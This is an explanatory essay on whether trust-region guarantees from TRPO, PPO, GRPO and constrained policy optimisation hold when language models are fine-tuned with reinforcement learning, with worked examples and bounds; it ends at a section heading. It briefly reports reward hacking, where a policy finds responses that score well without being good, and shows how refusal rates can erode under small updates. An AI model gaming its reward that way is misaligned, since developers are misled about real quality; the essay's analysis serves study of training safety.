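# Do trust-region guarantees hold when large language models are fine-tuned?

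## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and the idea of a trust region

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the network into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and works through mathematics. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

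Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning carries a risk because the model uses the same weights for every task. An update meant to improve algebra can also change how the model answers a request for help with a poison. Trust-region methods limit how far each update can move the model. Theorems show that, under such a limit, each update improves the model or at least cannot change it much. Researchers first proved and tested these results on problems such as simulated robots and Atari games. It is not obvious how much of the guarantee holds when a large pretrained language model is fine-tuned.

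### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings of the training run that produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step uses 32 questions and samples 16 responses to each, for a total of 512. A rule-based checker then scores the responses. For a mathematics problem, the main part of the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Where no checker exists, as with tone or helpfulness, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons between responses and use its score instead. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

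The raw reward is a poor training signal because a correct answer to an easy question provides very little information. Training instead relies on the advantage, which is how much better a response did than expected. If 4 of the 16 responses to a question are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

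The last part is the gradient update. For each response, the software computes the small change to the weights that would make that response more probable and multiplies it by the advantage. It then averages the results over the batch and moves the weights a short way in the resulting direction. In this simple form, every token in a response gets the same credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as an open difficulty, because when a long response gets a single reward at the end, it is hard to know which tokens contributed to it.

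### Reusing old samples

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written $\pi$. It gives each possible next token a probability, given the text so far. The number of tokens in a response is the horizon, $T$. The probability of a whole response is the product of its $T$ token probabilities, and $T$ can be large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 later in training.

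The rollout policy, $\mu$, is the policy that generated the responses used in the current update. At the start of each round, it is the same as the policy in training, apart from small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains. But generating text is slow, so engineers try to make several updates per round. Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, with an update after each. By the last mini-batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model generated those responses.

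Old samples are still usable if one reweights them. The importance ratio of a token is the new policy's probability for it divided by the rollout policy's:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $y_t$ is the sampled token and $s_t$ is the text before it. Take a response of three tokens with reward 1. The rollout policy gave its tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80, so the whole response had probability 0.16. An updated policy gives them 0.55, 0.42 and 0.76. The ratios are 1.10, 1.05 and 0.95, and their product is 1.097. The new policy would write this response about 10% more often, so one can count the old sample 1.097 times instead of generating a new one. Averaged over enough samples, this reweighting gives the new policy's expected reward exactly.

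With thousands of tokens, though, the product of the ratios swings over many orders of magnitude and the estimate becomes too noisy to use. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, spell out the standard way around this. Write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$, and ignore every term in which two or more of the $\delta$s multiply each other. The product then turns into a sum. In the example the sum is 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 1.10, very close to the true 1.097. Built this way, the estimate of the new policy's gain is the surrogate objective. In the version that Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use, each old response counts for its reward times the sum of its $\delta$s:

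$$\text{surrogate gain} = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \cdots + \delta_T)\, R\,\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward of a response, and the expectation runs over responses from the rollout policy.

If the policy moves further, to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 on the same three tokens, the ratios are 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1.35, so the response's true contribution to the gain is 0.35. The surrogate's estimate is 0.80, more than double. This error cannot be seen from the surrogate's value alone, and an optimiser that maximises the surrogate will move the policy towards gains that do not exist.

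The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the rollout policy for the surrogate to be trusted. The idea comes from numerical optimisation. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) made it popular in reinforcement learning with *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, which introduced TRPO, an algorithm that maximises the surrogate while capping the distance between the old policy and the new one. They also proved that a stricter version of the procedure never lowers expected reward, under assumptions that the practical algorithm only approximates.

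### Measuring the distance

Two definitions of "close" are in common use. For example, before an update, the first token of a policy's reply to a borderline request might be "Sure" with probability 0.60, "Sorry" with probability 0.30 and a single other token with probability 0.10. After the update, these probabilities might be 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

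$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.60-0.70| + |0.30-0.20| + |0.10-0.10|\right) = 0.10$$

Total variation (TV) is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event, which makes it the more useful of the two measures for safety. If TV is 0.10, no event's probability has risen by more than ten percentage points.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions:

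$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) = 0.60 \ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.70} + 0.30 \ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.20} + 0.10 \ln 1 \approx 0.029 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of KL when it is computed with natural logarithms.) KL is not symmetric, so its value depends on which policy comes first. With the new policy first, it is about 0.027 here, but the two orders can differ much more for other pairs of distributions. TRPO puts the old policy first, while the usual RLHF penalty puts the new one first.

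By Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a cap on KL also caps TV. In the example, 0.010 is below 0.0146. TV also equals half the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the rollout policy, where $r_t$ is the importance ratio. The ratio of a single sampled token therefore gives a rough estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved.

### PPO and GRPO

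TRPO is awkward to run on large networks because it needs second-order information about the objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its explicit cap with a much simpler device. For language models, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

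where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number, 0.2 in their suggestion. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of it.

Clipping affects only tokens that have already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. In the borderline-request example, suppose that replies beginning "Sure" scored well and those beginning "Sorry" scored badly. The ratio for "Sure" is 0.70/0.60, or 1.17, which is inside the interval, so the next gradient step still raises it. The ratio for "Sorry" is 0.67, already below 0.8, so the objective is flat and those samples contribute no gradient. If "Sorry" had instead become more likely despite its bad score, the minimum would be the unclipped term and the gradient step would lower its probability.

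Clipping only removes the incentive to move a token's probability further. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) points out that it sets no hard bound on the optimiser's step, the KL divergence or cumulative drift. All tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can keep lowering the probability of "Sorry" after its own gradient has gone to zero. Experiments on robots and on language models have found cases where this matters.

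PPO usually gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. This network is often about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each response with the others to the same question, exactly as in the 4-out-of-16 calculation above. For token $t$ of response $i$, GRPO computes the quantity below. It averages this over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, and maximises the expected result:

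$$\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

GRPO takes its clipping from PPO, and Qi and colleagues count it as a variant of PPO. The new term, which GRPO subtracts, is a KL penalty with strength $\beta$. PPO for language models normally has this penalty too, but subtracts it from the reward at each token. Guo and colleagues think that penalizing divergence at every token may implicitly discourage long responses.

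### Two distances

The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in that penalty is the reference policy, the fixed starting model, and the penalty grows with the trained policy's total drift from it. The trust region is instead a neighbourhood of the rollout policy, so it moves every time the software generates a new batch.

Changes that each stay within PPO's limit can add up quickly. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of "Sorry" by 0.8, the lower edge of PPO's interval, and gives the lost probability to "Sure". Every round is within the limit as measured from its own rollout policy. After ten rounds, however, the probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.03, and a model that refused almost a third of the time hardly ever refuses. The divergence from the reference policy does reflect this cumulative change, growing on this one token from 0.009 nats after the first round to about 0.25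 after the tenth. Whether the penalty prevents the change depends on $\beta$ and on how much reward there is to gain.

The literature often confuses limiting the size of each policy update with limiting the distance from the reference policy, where training starts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty for leaving the reference policy as "a trust-region penalty". *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region by the divergence from "a fixed reference policy", but then gives the old policy, which changes every round, as a typical choice. The original PPO paper adds to the confusion by testing a "KL penalty" that measures divergence from the old policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates the two limits under the heading "Double Regularization".

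Either limit can be missing in practice. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then still 1 when the software computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, reports a single update after each round of generation, so the KL penalty was the only one of the two limits acting on that run. Lambert also reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning models switch the KL penalty off. A run that takes one step per batch without a KL penalty has neither limit, even if its algorithm has "proximal" in its name.

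In an intermediate case, Guo and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, because the model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and they wanted to leave it room to explore. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it used 26 reference policies in succession. The penalty in such a run restrains drift only since the last replacement, and nothing in the objective measures the distance from the original model once the reference has been replaced.

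### What a guarantee might promise

People who call trust-region training "guaranteed" could have any of three claims in mind.

An improvement guarantee means that, if its conditions hold, an update increases expected reward. That reward is whatever the checker or reward model computes on the training prompts, and it can differ from what people wanted. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used rewards from preference models only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good. An improvement guarantee could still hold in such a case, even though the responses were not getting better.

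Another possible guarantee is that behaviour changes little. A theorem of this kind, called a shift bound, limits how much the probability of any behaviour can change. The bound does not depend on which behaviour is good, so it holds even when the reward is faulty. However, it preserves existing behaviour, including bad behaviour, and a change that is small overall can be large for a rare behaviour. A total variation (TV) distance of 0.10 over whole responses would allow a harmful behaviour to go from one response in a thousand to about one in ten.

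The most important claim for safety is that harm stays rare in absolute terms in actual use, including on prompts that nobody trained on. At a billion requests, a rate of one in a million still produces a thousand harmful responses. A small shift from the starting model ensures that harm stays rare only if that model was safe and the bound on the shift is small compared with the tolerable rate of harm. Harm can also stay rare after a large shift. A model retrained to answer only in French has moved about as far as total variation distance allows, but may be no more dangerous than before. Since each claim can be true while the others are false, every theorem, training record and experiment has to be tested against all three claims separately.

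## The original improvement theorems and what they assume

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity that the later improvement guarantees rely on. In their general setting, an agent in a state $s$ picks an action $a$, collects a reward and moves to another state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

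In the original theorems, this process can run forever. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average total of these discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $J(\pi)$ cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

### The performance difference lemma

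As before, $\mu$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one. The value $V_\mu(s)$ is the return that $\mu$ collects on average from state $s$ onwards. The advantage $A_\mu(s,a)$ is how much that return changes if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\mu$. Averaged over $\mu$'s own choices, the advantage is zero in every state. The lemma is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\mu(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

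The states and actions come from the new policy, but the advantages belong to the old one.

The proof starts from the fact that, on average, $A_\mu(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + \gamma V_\mu(s_{t+1}) - V_\mu(s_t)$. Multiplying this by $\gamma^t$ and summing over all steps cancels every value term except $-V_\mu(s_0)$, because each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the new policy's discounted reward minus $V_\mu(s_0)$. The discounted reward averages to $J(\pi)$, and $V_\mu(s_0)$ averages to $J(\mu)$ because both policies start from the same states.

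A two-move game, short enough to need no discount, illustrates the lemma. On the first move the player turns left or right. Turning right ends the game with a reward of 0, and turning left leads to a room with two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. The old policy turns left with probability 0.5 and then pulls the good lever with probability 0.2, so its expected return is 0.10. The new policy turns left with probability 0.6 and then pulls the good lever with probability 0.3, so its expected return is 0.18.

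Under the old policy, the advantages are +0.1 for turning left, −0.1 for turning right, +0.8 for the good lever and −0.2 for the bad one. The new policy's average advantage is therefore 0.02 on the first move and 0.10 in the room. The new policy reaches the room with probability 0.6, so the lemma gives 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08, which equals the difference between the two policies' returns.

The 0.6 is unknown at the time of the update because nobody has sampled from the new policy. The surrogate objective so uses the old policy's 0.5 and gives 0.07, which is 0.01 too low. That error is the product of two changes: the probability of reaching the room rises by 0.10, and play there improves by 0.10. Halving both changes would cut the error to a quarter but the gain only to about half. The gain therefore outweighs the error when the step is small enough, and the theorems work out how small that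 is.

### Conservative policy iteration

If the average advantage of the new policy is zero or more in every state, the lemma guarantees that the return does not fall. Learned estimates, though, will be wrong in some states. Kakade and Langford recall a known worst case for an agent that always takes the action that looks best. If the largest error in the value estimates is $e$, performance can fall by $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 times the error at $\gamma = 0.99$. On their scale, which runs from 0 to the largest possible reward $R$, the worst-case loss for an error of 1% of $R$ is almost twice the whole range.

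Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. In each state the agent follows the new, greedier policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. They proved that the return then changes by at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of $\pi'$ over the states that the old policy visits, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the average advantage of $\pi'$ in any single state. When $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, choosing $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the agent follows $\pi'$ on one step in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

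The full algorithm also accounts for sampling error. Given enough samples, the probability that every update improves the policy can be made as close to 1 as desired. But the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of actions, which is a factor of ten billion for a language model choosing among 100,000 tokens.

Kakade and Langford also assume that the agent can restart from a widely spread set of states, and their guarantee covers only the return measured from those states. They conclude that it is not possible in general for each update to also improve the return from the ordinary starting states. The mixing is awkward too, because after 1,000 updates the software has to store all 1,001 policies in the mixture. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) noted that the method still had no version that works with function approximators, such as neural networks,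 and keeps the per-step guarantee.

### The TRPO theorem

Schulman and colleagues got rid of the mixture. Their theorem compares any two policies. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest total variation between them in any state, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage of any action in any state, ignoring its sign. (PPO's clipping range uses the same letter but is unrelated.) Write $L_\mu(\pi)$ for the old return plus the surrogate gain. Then

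$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The proof imagines both policies running side by side from the same random seed. If their total variation never exceeds $\alpha$, one can arrange the sampling so that they choose different actions at any given step with probability at most $\alpha$. Until the first disagreement, both are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error. The probability of a disagreement before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. After one, the two may be in different states, but the new policy's average advantage lies within $2\alpha\varepsilon$ of zero everywhere, so the error at that step is at most $4\alpha\varepsilon$. Adding up the discounted errors gives

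$$\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}$$

and rounding this up gives the simpler penalty in the theorem.

Since $\alpha^2$ is never more than the largest KL divergence in any state, the same bound holds with $C \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ as the penalty, where $C = 4\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is the form that leads to an algorithm. If the current policy is $\pi_i$, define

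$$M_i(\pi) = L_{\pi_i}(\pi) - C \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_i, \pi)$$

and let the next policy, $\pi_{i+1}$, be the one that maximises $M_i$. Then

$$J(\pi_{i+1}) \;\ge\; M_i(\pi_{i+1}) \;\ge\; M_i(\pi_i) \;=\; J(\pi_i)$$

The first step follows from the theorem. The second holds because $\pi_{i+1}$ is the maximiser, so it scores at least as high as the current policy. The last holds because a policy's surrogate gain over itself and divergence from itself are both zero. The return therefore never decreases from one policy to the next.

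The chain holds for any policy whose $M_i$ is at least as high as the current policy's, not only for the one that maximizes $M_i$. But checking this condition requires exact advantages and the largest divergence over all states, including those the agent has never visited.

### How large the constant is

In their experiments, Schulman and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and a KL limit of 0.01. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the largest advantage is 1. That is generous, because an advantage could in principle be as large as the return itself. Then

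$$C = \frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{(0.01)^2} = 39{,}600$$

and a largest KL of 0.01 costs 396. The total return is at most 100. A bound that permits a loss of several hundred points out of 100 is vacuous: it is true, but it excludes nothing.

The surrogate gain cannot be large enough to offset the penalty at this step size. A KL of 0.01 keeps total variation below 0.1, so the average advantage in any state is at most 0.2 and the surrogate gain is at most 20. The unrounded penalty from the proof is about 36, much smaller than the rounded one, and it rules out a loss of more than 36 points when the surrogate gain is not negative. But 36 still exceeds the largest possible surrogate gain, so even this sharper version cannot guarantee that a step of that size is an improvement.

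With the paper's value of $C$, the gain can exceed the penalty only if the largest KL is below about 0.000026, roughly 1/400 of TRPO's limit. At best, the guaranteed gain is about a quarter of a point out of 100 per update. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical coefficient "leads to prohibitively small steps".

### What TRPO replaced

The algorithm that people run under the name TRPO therefore departs from the theorem in several places.

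| Procedure in the theorem | Substitute in TRPO |
|---|---|
| Penalty with coefficient $C$ | Fixed limit on KL, set by hand to 0.01 |
| Largest KL over all states | Average KL over states that the old policy visited |
| Exact advantages for every state and action | Estimates from sampled runs |
| Exact maximisation | One step, computed from a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of KL |

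A line search then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate improves and the sampled KL is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues found that without this check the algorithm occasionally took steps that wrecked performance. With it, TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits in simulation, and they report that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". That is an observation about a handful of tasks and no longer a consequence of the theorem. (Whether TRPO even keeps to its KL limit in practice is a matter for the ablation experiments on simulated robots.)

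For safety, the switch from the largest KL to the average is probably the most important of these changes. An average of 0.01 nats can come from a divergence of 10 nats on one state in a thousand and none elsewhere. On such a state, a policy that almost always refused could end up refusing about once in 22,000 times. Dangerous requests are usually rare in training data, so the average can stay small even if the policy's response to them changes this much. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the average did about as well, but they could compute the largest KL only on cart-pole, a pole-balancing task in which their policy had six parameters.

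TRPO also leaves out a safeguard used in older trust-region methods for numerical optimisation. Zhao, Li and Wen (2019) restore it in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization*. After each trial step, their algorithm divides the actual change in return by the change the surrogate predicted. It rejects the step and shrinks the region if this ratio is too low, and accepts the step and lets the region grow if the ratio is high. This replaces a worst-case constant with a measurement, but the measurement is noisy, so the algorithm has to allow for the spread of sampled returns. It also needs fresh samples from every trial policy, which takes a lot of compute when each sample is a long response.

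### Average divergence and a limit on harm

Achiam went back to the theorem itself to see whether it really needs the worst state. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, showed that the mix of states an agent visits can shift only in proportion to the average total variation between the policies, taken over states that the old policy visits. This leads to

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A_\mu(s,a)] - \frac{2\gamma\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\right]$$

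The average over $s$ discounts later states, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is now the largest average advantage of $\pi$ in any state. Software can estimate almost everything here from old samples except $\bar\varepsilon$, which is still a maximum over all states. Achiam notes that a worst-case value for $\bar\varepsilon$ may make the steps too small, while a guess may let performance fall. If the advantages contain errors, the penalty on each state grows by twice the largest error there, times the total variation.

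The same argument also covers harm, if one puts a safety cost in place of the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave each policy a cost to keep below a limit $d$, such as 1 for every step that a robot spends in an unsafe area. Their algorithm, CPO, maximises the surrogate for reward while keeping a matching surrogate for cost under the limit and the average KL under a radius $\kappa$. They present it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraint. Of the theorems in this line, it comes closest to the claim that matters most for safety, that harm stays below a stated level. The bound on the next policy's expected cost is

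$$J_{\text{cost}}(\pi_{i+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\bar\varepsilon_{\text{cost}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{cost}}$ is the cost counterpart of $\bar\varepsilon$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{cost}} = 1$, the second term is 1,400. An agent that spends every step in the unsafe area runs up a cost of 100. So the theorem permits the next policy to be unsafe all the time. To guarantee an excess of no more than 1, the radius would have to be about five billionths of a nat. These figures improve if no state changes much, because $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{cost}}$ then shrinks as well, but a limit on average KL does not ensure that.

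In experiments, CPO did far better than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. They also trained the first two to gather apples while avoiding bombs. TRPO, which ignores the cost, exceeded the limits. CPO held the cost close to its limit throughout training, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks. A standard alternative, which adjusts a penalty during training, usually ended within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. With fixed penalties, the results were sensitive to the coefficient. For the four-legged robot, a coefficient of 1 led to enormous safety costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

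Part of that success came from engineering that the theorem doesn't cover. When a bad step left the policy over its cost limit, a recovery step lowered the cost and ignored the reward. In most tasks, a learned model also predicted the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, and the software added that chance to the cost, which gave the robots a safety margin.

The limit also applies to the average cost, so the theorem does not distinguish slight harm in every episode from a disaster in very few of them. Either could produce an expected cost of 0.001.

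All these penalties contain $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Average-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) points out that the discounted bound becomes trivial for an agent judged on its long-run average reward, and derives a different bound. Language-model training usually has no discount either, but its responses are finite, and there are separate versions of the bound for that case.

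### Convergence proofs for PPO

None of this carries over directly to PPO. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on the surrogate, whereas the argument for TRPO requires a lower bound on the return. For example, if a rewarded response has two tokens whose importance ratios move to 1.2 and 0.8, both ratios are within PPO's clipping interval, so clipping has no effect. The objective does not change because +0.2 and −0.2 cancel, but the product of the ratios is 0.96, so the response has become 4% less likely.

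Researchers have therefore looked for theorems about where training ends up rather than about each update. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that a variant of PPO with a KL penalty approaches the best possible policy, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations. The policy in the proof is a very wide two-layer network that starts from random weights, stays within a fixed distance of them, and at first gives every action the same probability. A pretrained language model is close to the opposite, because all its useful knowledge lies in the changes training has made to its random initial weights.

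Liu and colleagues also remark that the older guarantees of steady improvement hold only in an idealised space of policies, where the action probabilities in each state can change independently. This condition seems slightly too strict given Achiam's argument. The chain of inequalities still holds in any restricted family of policies, including neural networks, because the current policy always belongs to the family. With a neural network, however, there is no practical way to carry out the maximisation exactly.

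Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, obtained the first results of this type for a variant with clipping. Their proof splits each update in two, first finding better action probabilities and then fitting the network to them by regression. Language-model software does not split the update this way. In their result, the clipping range affects only the constant in front of the convergence rate, which would be surprising if clipping were the source of PPO's guarantee.

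Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give the version closest to real software in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. They call PPO's link to TRPO "rather heuristic" and set it aside. They treat PPO as ordinary gradient ascent that reuses each batch several times in shuffled order, with a gradient that becomes more biased as the weights move away from those that generated the batch. They prove that this bias is at most a constant times the distance moved. It follows that, if the learning rate is small enough, at least one policy reached during training has a small expected gradient, up to error terms.

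A small gradient is a much weaker guarantee than steady improvement, because the return can fall between updates and the policy may be poor. Kakade and Langford had already given a two-state example where gradient ascent gets stuck on a long plateau because the agent almost stops visiting the state it still has to learn about. The probability of that state drops from 0.2 to as little as one in ten million.

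The proof by Döring and colleagues assumes that rewards are bounded, that the gradient of each log-probability is bounded and changes smoothly with the weights, and that the advantage estimates have limited bias. More training does not remove that bias, which leaves an error term that grows with the square of the number of steps in a response, a factor of about a billion for 32,768 tokens. Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge" and say they are meant only for structural understanding. They also leave out the KL penalty, simplify the clipping rule and defer GRPO to future work.

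The most recent analysis, *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), adds a value model that learns alongside the policy. It assumes that each round of updates stays within a KL budget instead of deriving this from clipping. It also requires every relevant action to keep a minimum probability, which it notes a limit on average KL does not ensure. It uses the inverse of that minimum as the cap on importance ratios, unless a smaller cap can be verified. If all 100,000 tokens of a vocabulary count as relevant, the minimum is at most one in 100,000, so the cap is at least 100,000, compared with the ratio of 1.2 at which PPO starts to clip.

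## The improvement bounds at the length of a language-model response

A discount makes little sense for a language model whose reward arrives only at the last token. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for a correct answer after 4,096 tokens would be multiplied by about $10^{-18}$. But with $\gamma = 1$, the classical penalty, which contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, is infinite for any change to the policy.

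*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a "vanishing theorem". In its version of the classical analysis, the guarantee covers only updates within a total variation of $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$ from the old policy. That radius is about 0.0013 at $\gamma = 0.99$, a hundred times smaller at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and zero at $\gamma = 1$, where the trust region contains only the old policy and the guarantee covers no change to it. The paper suggests that some positive radius may still keep training stable and proposes tuning it, but the theorem no longer guarantees improvement for a radius chosen that way.

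Responses end, however, so one can derive the bounds again for a fixed number of tokens, $T$, and avoid the infinite sums that cause the problem.

### An identity for finite responses

Qi and colleagues begin from the exact reweighting by the product of importance ratios, which makes the true gain the average of $R\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T - 1)$ over responses from the rollout policy. With $\delta_t = r_t - 1$ as before, the product expands into one term per token:

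$$r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T - 1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \,(r_{t+1} \cdots r_T)$$

The surrogate objective replaces every bracket with 1. Writing $S$ for the surrogate gain, this gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = S - \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,(1 - r_{t+1}\cdots r_T)\right]$$

In the earlier three-token response with ratios 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5, the first token's $\delta$ of 0.8 should be multiplied by 0.75, the product of the two later ratios. The second token's 0.5 should be multiplied by the last ratio, 0.5, and the third token's −0.5 counts in full. The corrected sum is 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0.35, which is the true contribution, while the surrogate gives 0.80. The difference of 0.45 is this response's share of $\Delta$.

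Each term of $\Delta$ multiplies a change at one token by a change in everything after it. Averaged over the rollout policy's tokens, $|\delta_t|$ is twice the total variation at that token. The size of the other factor averages to twice the total variation between the two policies' continuations, and each of the $T-t$ remaining tokens adds at most $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$, the largest total variation in any context. For rewards between 0 and 1, adding everything up gives

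$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; S - 2T(T-1)\left(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}\right)^2$$

The response length $T$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty is now finite but still severe. The surrogate gain cannot exceed $T \cdot D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$, so the bound can prove an improvement only if $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$ is below $1/(2(T-1))$, or about 0.00012 for a response of 4,096 tokens. A policy whose probability ratios all stayed within PPO's interval from 0.8 to 1.2 could have a total variation of 0.1, about 800 times this limit.

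Qi and colleagues also prove a second bound without the $T^2$. Total variation never exceeds 1, so they replace the shift in the continuations with 1 and obtain a penalty of $4\bar{D}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the total variation summed over the tokens of an average response. They recommend this bound for long responses because it is tighter there and closer to what PPO's clipping controls.

Yet the second bound can never guarantee an improvement. The positive part of $\delta_t$ averages to exactly the total variation at token $t$, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the surrogate gain is at most $\bar{D}$, a quarter of the penalty. The bound therefore always allows expected reward to fall by at least $3\bar{D}$. A lemma in the same paper gives a tighter limit on losses. It shows that the distribution over whole responses shifts by at most $\bar{D}$ in total variation, so expected reward cannot fall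 by more than $\bar{D}$, whatever the surrogate's value.

### Where each power of T comes from

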